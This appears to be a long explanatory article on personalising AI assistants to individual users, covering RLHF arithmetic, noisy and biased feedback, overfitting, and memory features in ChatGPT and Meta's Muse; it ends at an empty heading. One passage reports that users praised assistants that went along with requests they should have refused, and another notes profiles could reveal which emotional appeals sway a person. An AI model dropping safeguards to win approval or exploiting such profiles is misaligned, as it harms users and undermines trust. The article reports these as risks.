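# Risks of aligning AI assistants with individual users: noisy feedback, echo chambers and undisclosed use of preferences

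## What it means to align an assistant with one person

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further so that its answers suit its users. Researchers call this second step alignment, which means making a system's behaviour fit human intentions, preferences and values. In the early years of these assistants, alignment produced a single model with the same general behaviour for everybody. Personalised alignment adapts the model's behaviour to one user's preferences, values or circumstances.

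An ordinary language model gives each next word a probability that depends on the words before it, p(w_t | w_<t). In a personalised model, the probability also depends on the user, U_i, and becomes p(w_t | w_<t, U_i). Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), who use this notation in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, compare the ordinary model to an off-the-shelf suit, which fits people of average build well enough, and the personalised one to a bespoke suit. Unlike a tailor, who can measure a customer directly, the developer of an assistant has to infer a user's preferences from ratings, remarks and old conversations, and much of the difficulty comes from that step.

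### How ordinary training pools preferences

The standard method for aligning an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The two responses and the rater's choice form a preference pair. Developers use many thousands of these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores how much a person would like a given response. They then adjust the assistant so its responses score higher.

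The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking things by paired comparison, connects the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1. Since sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, the formula predicts that raters will pick A about 73 times in 100. With a gap of 0 they would pick A 50 times in 100, and with a gap of 3 about 95 times. Training works in reverse, starting from the recorded choices and searching for the scores that make those choices most likely.

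The formula has no term for the person who chose. Suppose one user, Ana, wants bare answers, and another, Ben, wants background and caveats. Offered a short response A and a long response B, Ana picks A 95% of the time and Ben picks B 95% of the time. A reward model fitted to Ana alone would put the gap near +3, and one fitted to Ben alone would put it near −3. If equal numbers of their choices are pooled, A wins half the time, so the gap is 0. Two people who did not care about length would have produced the same result. In *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) write the pooled preference as this kind of average over individual users.

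When raters split unevenly, training can magnify the majority's preference. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, gives an example in which 60% of raters prefer direct responses and 40% prefer nuanced caveats. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two responses' scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The next stage of training pushes the assistant towards the higher-scoring, direct response, usually with a penalty that keeps it near its starting behaviour. The optimal model under that penalty multiplies the starting odds of a direct answer by e^(gap/β), where β sets the penalty's strength. With even starting odds and β at 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, so the assistant gives the direct answer about 98% of the time, even though only 60% of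 raters preferred it.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, define the reward as r(x, y, u), the score of response y to request x for user u, so the same response can score differently for different users. Guan and colleagues give a simple version, which multiplies the response's rating on each quality by the user's stance towards that quality, on a scale from −1 to 1, and adds the results. If a short response rates 0.9 for brevity and 0.2 for detail, it scores 0.72 − 0.06 = 0.66 for Ana, whose stances are 0.8 and −0.3. For Ben, whose stances are −0.3 and 0.8, it scores −0.27 + 0.16 = −0.11. Most studies hold these stances constant, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, although a person may want professional answers to technical questions and warmth in casual talk.

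### Explicit and implicit feedback

Ana's 0.8 has to come from feedback, which can be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is what she deliberately tells the system, such as a rating, a correction or a written instruction. Implicit feedback is what the system infers from things she does for other reasons, such as how she phrases requests, which answers she edits and when she gives up on a conversation.

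OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement about ChatGPT's memory, gives examples ranging from explicit instructions to facts that only imply a preference. "Don't bring up Stan again" is an instruction. "I'm vegetarian" states a constraint, which the user presumably expects to apply to later meal plans. "I live near San Francisco" states a fact, from which the system should infer that local suggestions are welcome. Other signals are even further from anything the user chose to say. Meta tells users of its Meta AI assistant that it personalises responses using age, gender and interests drawn from activity across its products, including the advertisements a person looks at.

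Explicit and inferred preferences often mix. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a user rejects a theoretical account of quantum computing, prefers practical travel tips for Japan to a cultural history, and prefers speaking techniques to a passage on Greek rhetoric. The system infers that the user likes practical explanations, so when the user asks about blockchain, it favours an analogy with a shared notebook. The user made each choice explicitly, but the general rule is the system's guess, and it would be a poor one if the user had a blockchain exam next week.

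According to Kirk and colleagues, profiling and invasions of privacy are more likely when a system learns traits implicitly, while explicit ratings do more to reinforce a user's own selection biases. They also do not assume that the user would endorse a personalised result on reflection, especially when it is based on implicit signals.

### How assistants adapt, and what current products use

The easiest way to personalise an assistant is to put text about the user into the prompt, the material the model reads before it answers. This text may be a user profile (a short description that the user wrote or the system inferred) or standing instructions about how to respond. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change. With retrieval from memory, the system also stores information from earlier conversations, searches it when a new request arrives and adds whatever looks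 relevant to the prompt. Gârbacea notes that long histories have to be condensed into summaries that lose information, and that prompts change surface behaviour more readily than they change how the model reasons.

Other methods alter what the system has learned. A developer can build a reward model that takes the user as an input, r(x, y, u), and use its scores either to train the assistant or to steer the wording as the assistant writes. Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024) train a small user model jointly with the language model or reward model, so that one shared system can serve many people. A developer can instead fine-tune separately for each user, usually by leaving the main model fixed and training a small add-on called an adapter. This is more affordable than it sounds, since Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor. However, Xie and colleagues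 observe that one person's interactions are frequently too few for meaningful learning.

Consumer products rely mainly on text, as far as their makers describe them. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on custom instructions, saved memories, past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. The saved memories of 2024 were short notes, which ChatGPT mostly wrote on a strong cue such as "remember". Since 2025 a background process has also gone through past chats and written up what it finds without being asked, and in June 2026 OpenAI rebuilt memory around that process. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with headings such as work, hobbies and travel. On OpenAI's own test of whether answers take account of personal preferences, the score rose from 31.4% for the 2024 system to 71.3%.

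Meta's Muse, a personal agent released in September 2026, collects both kinds of feedback. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can name their agent and set how it communicates. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that Muse also keeps files about each user, updates them hourly and analyses the day's conversations every night. Muse's internal instructions include a sample entry for a preference the user never stated: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

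OpenAI's Dots, always-on agents that also appeared in September, learn continuously from feedback and pick up a user's preferences, way of thinking and expected quality of work, according to the Japanese launch notice, *dots のご紹介* (2026). This could be done by storing notes about the user or by retraining the model. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude also accept standing instructions and can draw on earlier conversations. Neither OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's memory nor TIME's report on Muse describes a separate model for each user. This evidence suggests that per-user fine-tuning is still mostly a research method.

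### Style, knowledge and values

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) distinguish three kinds of personalisation that are often grouped together. An assistant can adapt its style, such as length, formality or technical level, which they call preference personalisation. It can also retain and use knowledge about the user, or adapt to the user's values and ideology.

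OpenAI's demonstration of memory is a clear example of an assistant using knowledge about a user in a way that seems to harm no one. The user asks what to buy for automatic flash control in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out what is compatible. With memory, it already has a record of the user's camera, housing and flashes, and it recommends a specific trigger that fits them.

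Guan and colleagues use the question of what happens after death as an example. For one user, their preferred response describes the end of brain activity and the clinical evidence for it. For another, it offers the assurance of eternal life through faith in Christ. These answers differ in what they assert as well as in tone. A mistake about style wastes a little of the user's time, and a mistake about the camera becomes clear when the part does not fit. It is hard even to say what would count as a mistake about values, because the believer who asks may want comfort, or may be in doubt and want to hear the other side.

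### The case for personalisation

Many researchers nonetheless think that personalising an assistant is fairer than aligning it with a small group of raters. Kirk and colleagues call the raters' influence the "tyranny of the crowdworker". When they wrote in 2023, alignment projects typically relied on fewer than 100 raters, most of them in the United States. Five contractors had supplied half the data for one OpenAI project, and about 20 workers had supplied 80% of an Anthropic data set. Gârbacea more recently put the number at a few thousand raters for billions of users. On this view, an ordinary assistant is already personalised to its raters, so it isn't a neutral alternative.

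Training an assistant on pooled ratings disadvantages people whose preferences differ from the raters'. Gârbacea points out that the disadvantage accumulates when someone is in the minority on formality, detail and communication style at once. People who are usually in the majority can be affected too. If three independent traits each split 60 to 40, an assistant that follows the majority on all three completely suits only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of users. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Garbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) reports a similar problem with rankings of language models, where the aggregate ranking fails to capture individual preferences for most users. Cultural differences add to the disadvantage. When asked what a wedding looks like, one early OpenAI system put Western customs first. Kirk and colleagues say the people disadvantaged also include speakers of dialects that current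 models serve badly and people whose disabilities call for a different way of communicating.

The remaining arguments for aligning an assistant with one person are autonomy and usefulness. A person who can tell an assistant how to behave does not have to accept a company's idea of good behaviour or keep repeating the same corrections. On LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models, Gârbacea reports gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models. Those gains deserve some caution as evidence about assistants, because LaMP largely tests whether a model can predict a person's labels and ratings or write titles the way that person would, which is a different task from giving that person a good answer.

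Gârbacea also argues, persuasively, that hundreds of millions of people using pooled models doesn't show that those models are good enough, because satisfied users have never seen the alternative and averages hide the people a model serves badly. She proposes "bounded personalization" to address the worry that a billion different assistants would leave no common standard to hold companies to. Under this approach, style, tone and level of expertise may vary freely, value-laden topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety stay the same for everyone. Kirk and colleagues had proposed limits in 2023, set at three levels by governments, companies and users.

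Gârbacea's answer on manipulation is weaker. She grants that a detailed profile could show a system which arguments and emotional appeals work on a particular person, but responds that forcing everyone into majority preferences is also manipulation, through homogenisation. That may be true, but a uniform assistant cannot exploit one person's particular weaknesses. She answers the objection that preferences shift with mood and framing by calling for more sophisticated models, but these generally need more data, and one user supplies little of it.

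The boldest claim in the paper is that personalisation is a Pareto improvement, in which users with minority preferences gain and nobody else loses. That holds if the system infers each user's preferences correctly and if giving people what they prefer also serves them well, but either condition can fail. An assistant with only a few judgements from one person may learn noise, which is variation that would not recur if the person judged again. An assistant that has learned the person's views accurately may repeat them back and leave out the alternatives. In both cases the user may have no way to notice, because users mostly can't see what the company has recorded, what the system has inferred, or how either affected a given answer.

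## How far one person's feedback can be trusted

An assistant that adapts to one person treats each rating as evidence of what that person will want next time. A rating can be poor evidence because the user skimmed one of the responses, pressed the wrong button or had no opinion to begin with. Such ratings add noise, which is variation that doesn't reflect a stable preference.

### Noise and three things that look like it

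Ratings can conflict for reasons other than noise. A person's preference can depend on the situation, and change back when the situation returns. It can also change over time without changing back, as when a beginner in statistics wants every term explained but finds the explanations tedious a year later. And two people can disagree, as Ana and Ben do about length.

A preference that changes with the day and a fixed preference reported with random errors can be hard to tell apart in a record of ratings. Suppose a user, Carla, always rates short answers up from Monday to Friday and long ones up at weekends. If she rates one answer a day and the dates are ignored, she appears to favour short answers 5 times in 7. So does someone who always prefers short answers but misjudges them 2 times in 7. Asking Carla again helps only if the interval is right. After seven days she repeats every choice.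 After three days she repeats only the choices she made on a Monday, Tuesday or Friday, which is 3 in 7, or 43%. Independent random errors around a fixed preference cannot push long-run agreement below 50%, so a figure that low would suggest a pattern.

Even a perfect weekly pattern could have several causes. Carla may want quick answers for work and long ones for her hobbies, in which case a hobby question on a Wednesday evening calls for a long answer. Her partner may use the account at weekends, in which case the ratings come from two people with different preferences. If the record covers only one Thursday, Friday and Saturday, a change of mind would explain it equally well. To choose between these explanations, the system needs several weeks of ratings and the topic of each request. If it treats the weekend ratings as noise in the meantime, it will give answers of the wrong length every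 weekend.

People can often tell whether a preference applies when they know the situation. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on the use of remembered preferences, two annotators independently judged whether a stored preference applied in each of 400 situations and agreed on 99.25% of them. However, the researchers had written and revised those situations for this test, and real requests often don't describe the situation. A person can also switch standards between judgements. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes an annotator who prefers sentence 1 to sentence 2 and sentence 2 to sentence 3 for their grammar, but prefers sentence 3 to sentence 1 for its fluency. These choices are circular even though each has a sensible reason.

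### Asking the same people again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the repeat test closest to ordinary use of an assistant. In it, 87 people judged pairs of responses to requests from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one response in each pair drew on personal information, and participants did not consistently prefer it. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 pairs (68.0%), compared with about 50% expected from random choices.

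To see what this implies about a single rating, suppose that the person has a stable preference for one response in each pair, and that each judgement matches it with probability p, independently of the other judgement. The two judgements agree if both match the preference or both miss it:

P(same choice twice) = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.68 gives p = 0.8. (The equation's other solution, 0.2, would mean that people usually choose the response they like less.) On these assumptions, a single rating is wrong one time in five. A majority of three ratings of the same pair is wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. A majority of five is wrong about 6% of the time.

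| First judgement | Same choice after three days | Agreement | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 0.71 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 0.85 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 0.80 |

It makes sense that people repeat strong preferences more often, and this is somewhat reassuring because a mistake about a slight preference does the user little harm. But with groups this small, the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the overall agreement rate is roughly 57% to 78%, so p could be anywhere between about 0.69 and 0.87. The real uncertainty is larger, because the judgements came from only ten people, and those who return for a second session may be more careful than those who don't.

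The answer scale also had a middle option, "about the same", and a change from a preference to a tie counts as a failure to repeat. Ties could explain many of the 24 changed answers. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged the same 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. If that share applied here, about 15 of the changes would be moves to a tie and only 9 would be reversals. Agreement among the remaining 60 pairs would be 85%, and p would be about 0.92. These figures are only illustrative, because the 63% describes disagreement between different people rather than changes in one person's answers.

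The calculation also assumes that p is the same for every pair, which is surely wrong. Suppose instead that people have a firm preference on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. They would still agree with themselves 68% of the time, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. But collecting five ratings instead of one would not help with the 64%, because people have no preference on those pairs.

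A person's two answers may not be independent, which can raise or lower agreement. Someone who remembers their first answer will tend to repeat it, and so will someone who always picks the longer response out of habit. Both raise agreement without making the judgements better evidence of what the person wants. A real change of mind within the three days lowers agreement, and the formula counts it as noise. People may also judge everyday alternatives less consistently, because these are usually more alike than the pairs in the study. From each person's 100 candidate pairs, the researchers kept the 15 in which personal information made the most substantial difference.

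A rough working figure for the error rate is therefore one in five. Taking a majority of repeated ratings would reduce the error, but this is harder in practice because hardly anyone rates the same pair five times. A system has to combine ratings of different responses on different topics instead, which reduces noise only to the extent that those ratings reflect the same preference.

By the same arithmetic, two people with identical tastes who each judged with p = 0.8 would agree on only 68% of pairs. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, annotators agreed with other annotators 67.0% of the time on average. The two studies used different materials and measured agreement differently, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other. But if two raters judge a pair once each and disagree, that is weak evidence that they want different things. To learn how much people's tastes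 differ, a developer needs to ask at least some of them to judge the same pair twice.

### Whether there is a preference to find

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether people who give inconsistent answers have firm preferences. Philip Converse studied interviews with the same American voters at intervals of about two years. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 took the same side both times, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. He concluded that a minority held firm opinions, while many others had none and answered more or less at random. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued that voters had stable attitudes and that nearly all of the inconsistency came from vague questions and answer categories.

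Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out that two interviews with the same person are not enough to distinguish a real change of attitude from random fluctuation. Data from people interviewed three or five times suggest that almost all of the instability is random. This also gives some support to treating changes over three days as noise, although opinions about public policy may be more settled than opinions about a chatbot's answer.

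Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, reject both explanations. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of respondents changed their answer when the same two-way question came up again in the same survey after a few similar ones. By the formula above, that gives a p of about 0.87. Memory seems to have played little part. In earlier surveys of this design, reported by Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a question twice. Rewording flawed questions made no clear difference, which counts against Achen's explanation.

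Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people decide. In one experiment, they told respondents that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, and asked them to vote for four offices. Voting for A every time was the best strategy, yet about 45% split their votes. Some may have been hedging on purpose, so this is weaker evidence than the repeated questions. The results on speed are more directly useful for feedback on AI. People who spent two seconds on a question changed their answers about half the time, as they would have if they had flipped a coin. The rate fell to 22% at around ten seconds and stayed there for people who took longer.

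Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same problem in ratings of AI responses. They compared 683 pairs of scores from PRISM, a data set in which people score chatbot answers. Each pair came from one person scoring identical or nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of the pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

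The researchers then sorted 44 large inconsistencies on identical content by likely cause. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as faulty measurement, such as careless reading, and one as a real but unsettled attitude. In one case of a constructed preference, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The researchers inferred these causes from the content, so the labels are less certain than the inconsistencies themselves. In a second data set, on harmful requests, demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. A company therefore probably can't predict from a profile whose ratings to trust, and would have to test each user's consistency directly.

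What a system should do depends on which explanation is correct. If the user has no preference, the rating should not change the assistant's behaviour. If the question was vague, the system should ask a more specific one, such as whether the answer was too long, instead of asking for a thumbs up or down. If people choose partly at random, some error will remain however good the question is, but their choices can still carry information. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of comparable situations has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be reasonable.

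### Room for personalisation

Noise also limits how much personalisation could improve an assistant. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the "room for personalization" as the gap between how well a single shared model predicts a person's choices, the lower bound, and how consistent that person is, the upper bound. There is little to gain if everyone wants the same thing, because the shared model is already good, or if people contradict themselves as often as they disagree with one another.

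The repeat test gives a range for the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting a person's ratings. For example, a person's two ratings of the same pair might match 68% of the time. If they have firm preferences on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the highest possible accuracy is also 68%. If p, the chance that a rating reflects their stable preference, is 0.8 on every pair, a model that knew those preferences perfectly would match 80% of their new ratings. Self-agreement is therefore the low end of the range. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model, which predicts strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy, as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people repeat them. That is true if people have firm preferences on some of those pairs and choose at random on the rest. If p is 0.85 for every strong preference, the model is still about 12 points below the highest possible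 accuracy.

Noise also shrinks the gain that a test can detect. Let s be the share of pairs on which the shared model matches the person's stable preference. Measured against noisy ratings, the advantage of a perfect personal model is

(1 − s) × (2p − 1)

With s at 0.7 and no noise, the gap is 30 points. With p at 0.8, the shared model scores 62% and the perfect model 80%, so the gap shrinks to 18 points.

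Most of the data sets that Dong and colleagues examined leave this problem out. The exception is Reddit TL;DR, in which people chose between summaries of posts. The majority's choice matched each of the five busiest annotators 81–87% of the time. Guessing from reliability scores for questionnaires, Dong and colleagues think human consistency probably does not exceed 0.9. If so, personalisation could raise the match by at most 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the annotator.

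The other two data sets are synthetic. P-SOUPS simulates users with deliberately opposed tastes, so the majority's choice matches any one of them only 51–59% of the time. Personal-LLM uses eight reward models as its users. These simulated users are perfectly consistent, so the upper bound is 100%, which leaves 41–49 points of room for personalisation in P-SOUPS. If they erred one time in five, that room would shrink to about 25–29 points. As expected, personalisation methods gained most on P-SOUPS and little on TL;DR. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that perfect consistency is an idealisation, but defend synthetic data as a controlled way to compare methods when real data is expensive and private. That is reasonable for ranking methods, but results on synthetic data are a poor guide to how much or how soon a real user would benefit.

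### Thumbs, clicks and other biased signals

The studies so far asked people to compare responses carefully, but ordinary users rarely give feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant, Cider Chat, for nine weeks. They pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), or roughly one rating for every two users. At that rate, a typical user would take about a year and a half to give five ratings for a majority vote.

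Developers therefore turn to implicit feedback, which is plentiful but often biased. Random noise tends to cancel out as feedback accumulates, but a bias pushes the same way each time, so more data makes the system more confident in the wrong conclusion. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of user experience, treats a quick follow-up message as a sign that the user skimmed the response and was dissatisfied. That may often be right, but Ana, who wants bare answers, might find what she needs in the first line and immediately ask her next question. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) found that mouse movements helped predict which response people preferred. Part of that signal came from scrolling, which only long responses require.

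A user's silence is also ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may not copy a response, and that users react more readily to some responses than to others. People have more reason to copy a block of code than an explanation, for example. A system that counts copying as approval could wrongly record a preference for code over explanations when the user valued both.

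Feedback in a user's next message can also mislead. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two large collections of real conversations and found that praise was rare and that the requests leading to it were slightly more toxic than average. Users tended to praise the assistant when it went along with something it should have refused, so training on this praise would teach an assistant to drop its safeguards. Feedback was also hard to recognise. When GPT-4o mini labelled every turn in a conversation, it found only about 36% of the turns that contained feedback, and about 39% of the turns it flagged contained none. Training on the content of users' complaints improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

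Implicit feedback also depends on what the product shows people. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) warns that even small interface changes can alter the amount and kind of feedback, so a user's tastes may appear to change because a button moved. It also notes that such feedback tends to reinforce what people already do and seldom reveals new things they might like. If Carla's assistant has only ever given her short answers on workdays, her clicks cannot show whether she would sometimes have preferred a long one.

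## Overfitting when a model learns from a few judgements

A model overfits when it learns accidental features of a small data set, which makes its predictions for new cases worse. If about one rating in five is wrong, an assistant that treats every rating as correct will learn preferences the user does not have. The same can happen when the user has no opinion, because a few arbitrary choices often look like a pattern.

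### False preferences from random choices

Suppose an assistant tracks 20 style traits, such as length, formality and humour, and a new user, Dan, has no preference on any of them. For each trait, he compares five pairs of responses and chooses at random. His five choices have 2⁵ = 32 equally likely outcomes. In one of them he picks the response with more of the trait every time, and in five he picks it four times. Another six outcomes favour the response with less of the trait by the same margins. So each trait has a 12/32, or 0.375, chance of showing a lead of at least 4 to 1. If the assistant treats such a lead as a preference, it will infer an average of 20 × 0.375 = 7.5 false preferences. The chance that it infers none is about 1 in 12,000.

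A rule that followed the majority of Dan's choices on each trait would match about 69% of the choices it had learned from and 50% of his next ones. More data would fix this, but Dan would have to make many more comparisons. With 20 per trait, or 400 in total, the expected number of traits with a lead of at least 16 to 4 drops to about 0.24. Real pairs differ in many traits at once, so he would need fewer comparisons, but the expected number of false preferences after five pairs is still 7.5.

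Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, measured this kind of overfitting in trained models. Their users were ten fantasy role-playing characters, and GPT-4o chose one of three actions on each character's behalf in a series of situations. On average, a full reward model trained on 64 of one character's choices reproduced 97.9% of those choices but predicted only 62.6% of new ones. Guessing would have scored 33.3%.

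Their alternative had 20 adjustable weights per user. GPT-4o read the questionnaire, without seeing anyone's choices, and named 20 features on which the responses differed. A small language model scored every response on each feature from 1 to 5, and training set the weights to best explain the user's choices. This model matched 71.7% of the training choices and 63.9% of new ones. The full reward model matched 26 percentage points more of the training choices but predicted new ones no better. When the researchers built both on a different small model, the 20-weight version predicted 69.4% of new choices and the full reward model 63.9%.

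A company that tested a personalised model only on the ratings used to train it could easily conclude that the model was almost perfect. The problem would be worse with a human user, whose ratings may include mistakes. If one in five of those ratings were wrong, a model that reproduced 98% of them would have learned at least 18 wrong ratings for every 100 it was trained on.

### Shrinkage and its price

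Statisticians deal with small samples by shrinkage, which pulls an estimate for one person towards the group average, more strongly when there is little data on that person. The simplest version treats the group average as a number of extra observations:

estimate = (k + m × g) / (n + m)

A user's preference can be estimated as (k + m × g) / (n + m), where k is the number of times the user made a certain choice out of n, g is the group's average rate, and m is the number of observations the average counts as. Suppose a user picked the short answer in 4 of 5 comparisons, the group average is 50%, and m is 10. The estimate is (4 + 5) / (5 + 10), or 60%, compared with 80% from the user's choices alone. If the user continues at the same rate and picks the short answer in 40 of 50 comparisons, the estimate rises to 75%.

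This would stop Dan's false preferences from having any effect if the assistant changes its style only when an estimate is above 70%, since even 5 out of 5 gives only 67%. But a user with a real preference must then make the same choice seven times in a row before anything changes.

The right value of m depends on how much people differ. If the average is 50%, an m of 10 suits a population in which about two thirds of users have true rates between 35% and 65%. If everyone were like Ana or Ben, who pick their preferred length 95% of the time, m should be about 0.2, and the estimate after 4 short choices out of 5 would fall only from 80% to about 79%. To set m properly, a developer has to separate real differences between users from noise, which again requires asking some people the same question twice.

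Shrinkage works worst for people with unusual tastes. Suppose the group picks short answers only 20% of the time. Ana picks the short answer five times out of five, but her estimate is (5 + 2) / 15, or 47%, so the assistant keeps giving her long answers although she has never chosen one. She needs seven short choices in a row before her estimate passes 50%. Ben, who shares the majority's taste, gets the right length before he has rated anything. Pooled training puts people like Ana at the same disadvantage, which personalisation was supposed to correct.

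The idea extends to models with many weights per user. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), on image generation, splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation and limits the deviation's size, which makes the estimates less erratic when pairs are few. A more flexible approach pulls a user's estimated weights towards those of people with similar tastes. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) groups earlier users into clusters, but reserves some probability for newcomers who resemble none of them. If the clusters predict worse than a model that learns each user separately, it also stops using them to choose which pairs to show. But that check relies on earlier users' choices, so the clusters can pass it and still be wrong about a particular newcomer.

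Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, tested how much information from similar users helps a model predict a user's choices. Their model writes a scoring guide for a user and then scores responses by it. On a set of real chatbot conversations, it predicted 72.7% of users' choices. Combining 16 guides for the user with guides from the 8 most similar users raised this to 75.9%. With 16 similar users, accuracy fell to 72.6%, presumably because the additional users were less similar. Using only similar users gave 66.9%.

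An assistant can also track its uncertainty, and ask the user or leave its behaviour unchanged when the range of plausible values is wide. After a user chooses the short answer 4 times out of 5, the estimate of 60% has a 90% range of roughly 40% to 80%. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates such ranges for the weight a user gives to each of several qualities. In simulations, the 90% ranges contained the true weight 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. However, the simulated users followed the formula that the method assumes, unlike Carla, who wants short answers on workdays and long ones at weekends.

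### How the main methods limit overfitting

The most direct method trains a separate reward model for each user, using only that user's pairs. It has no built-in protection against overfitting, so it needs either a lot of data or a very small model, such as the one with 20 weights. The other main methods all use information from other people.

**User embeddings with a mixed loss.** Li and colleagues train one reward model for everybody and give each user an embedding, a list of numbers that the model reads along with the request and the response. For every recorded choice, training improves two predictions, one for this user and one for a generic user:

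loss = −[α log P(choice | user) + (1 − α) log P(choice | generic user)]

When the weight α is 1, only the personal prediction counts. With a lower α, the model must also work for people in general, so a few odd ratings can shift one user's embedding but have little effect on the shared model. A new user has no embedding yet, so the system needs more training before it can serve them.

Variational preference learning uses an encoder, a network that reads a user's pairs and produces a range of plausible numerical descriptions of their taste. A second network scores responses using a description drawn from that range. Training penalises the encoder for moving far from a common starting distribution, so a few pairs should move it only a little. Sometimes the penalty dominates training so completely that the encoder gives nearly the same output for everybody, and the result is a pooled model.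 This may have happened in the tests by Dong and colleagues, where the method's accuracy matched the pooled model's to two decimal places for each of eight simulated users.

In group preference optimisation, developers train a module on many users' choices to predict a person's other choices from a few examples. The module takes a new user's choices as input and its weights don't change, so it cannot memorise that user's mistakes. A misleading example can still sway its predictions.

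**Meta reward modelling.** *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores a response as a weighted sum of two reward functions that all users share, so the model learns only two weights per person. Training starts every user from the same weights and moves them one small step towards the weights that best fit a tenth of that user's preference pairs. It then tests the adjusted weights on the other nine tenths, and updates the starting weights and the shared functions so that such a step gives better predictions. Users whose preferences the model predicts badly count for more in this update. One small step cannot move a new user's weights far from the starting weights, so the method is a form of shrinkage towards a starting point learned in training.

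On human data, meta reward modelling did only slightly better than a pooled model. PRISM, a collection of scored chatbot answers, has about six conversations per user in this test, half of them for training. Meta reward modelling predicted 65.3% of choices there, compared with 64.4% for the pooled model. On Reddit TL;DR, with 100 pairs per existing user and 50 per new user, it predicted 69.6%, compared with 67.8% for the pooled model. Some of the improvement came from a newer base model. With the older version, which most of the competing methods apparently used, meta reward modelling scored 64.9% on PRISM and 68.8% on Reddit TL;DR.

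**Uncertainty-aware reward factorisation.** Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, also use a weighted sum of shared functions, 8 or 12 of them, each tied to a style. Every pair from a user yields an estimate of their taste with its own margin of error. The method averages these estimates, giving the more precise ones more weight, and the margin narrows as pairs accumulate. It then weights each style by how closely it matches the result. When the styles that might fit the user disagree about a pair of responses, a correction used in training pulls the prediction towards 50%:

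P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(d / √(1 + πv/8))

In this formula, d is the average difference in score between A and B, and v is the variance of that difference across the styles. If d is 1 and the styles agree, so that v is 0, the formula gives 73%, as the Bradley-Terry model would. If d is still 1 but v is 4, it gives 65%.

With 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 pairs from each new PRISM user, this method was more accurate than the competitors tested, and its lead was largest, at 1.9 points, with a single pair. Across all PRISM users, it scored 61.8%, against 60.1% for a pooled model. Its predicted probabilities differed from the actual rates by 2.7 points on average, compared with 8.4 for the pooled model. On Reddit TL;DR, with 150 pairs per existing user, this error was slightly larger than the pooled model's. Accuracy fell when Lee and colleagues removed the pull towards the shared styles. It also fell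 when they made the pull 100 times stronger than the best setting, probably because the stronger pull erased personal differences.

### Eight methods on three data sets

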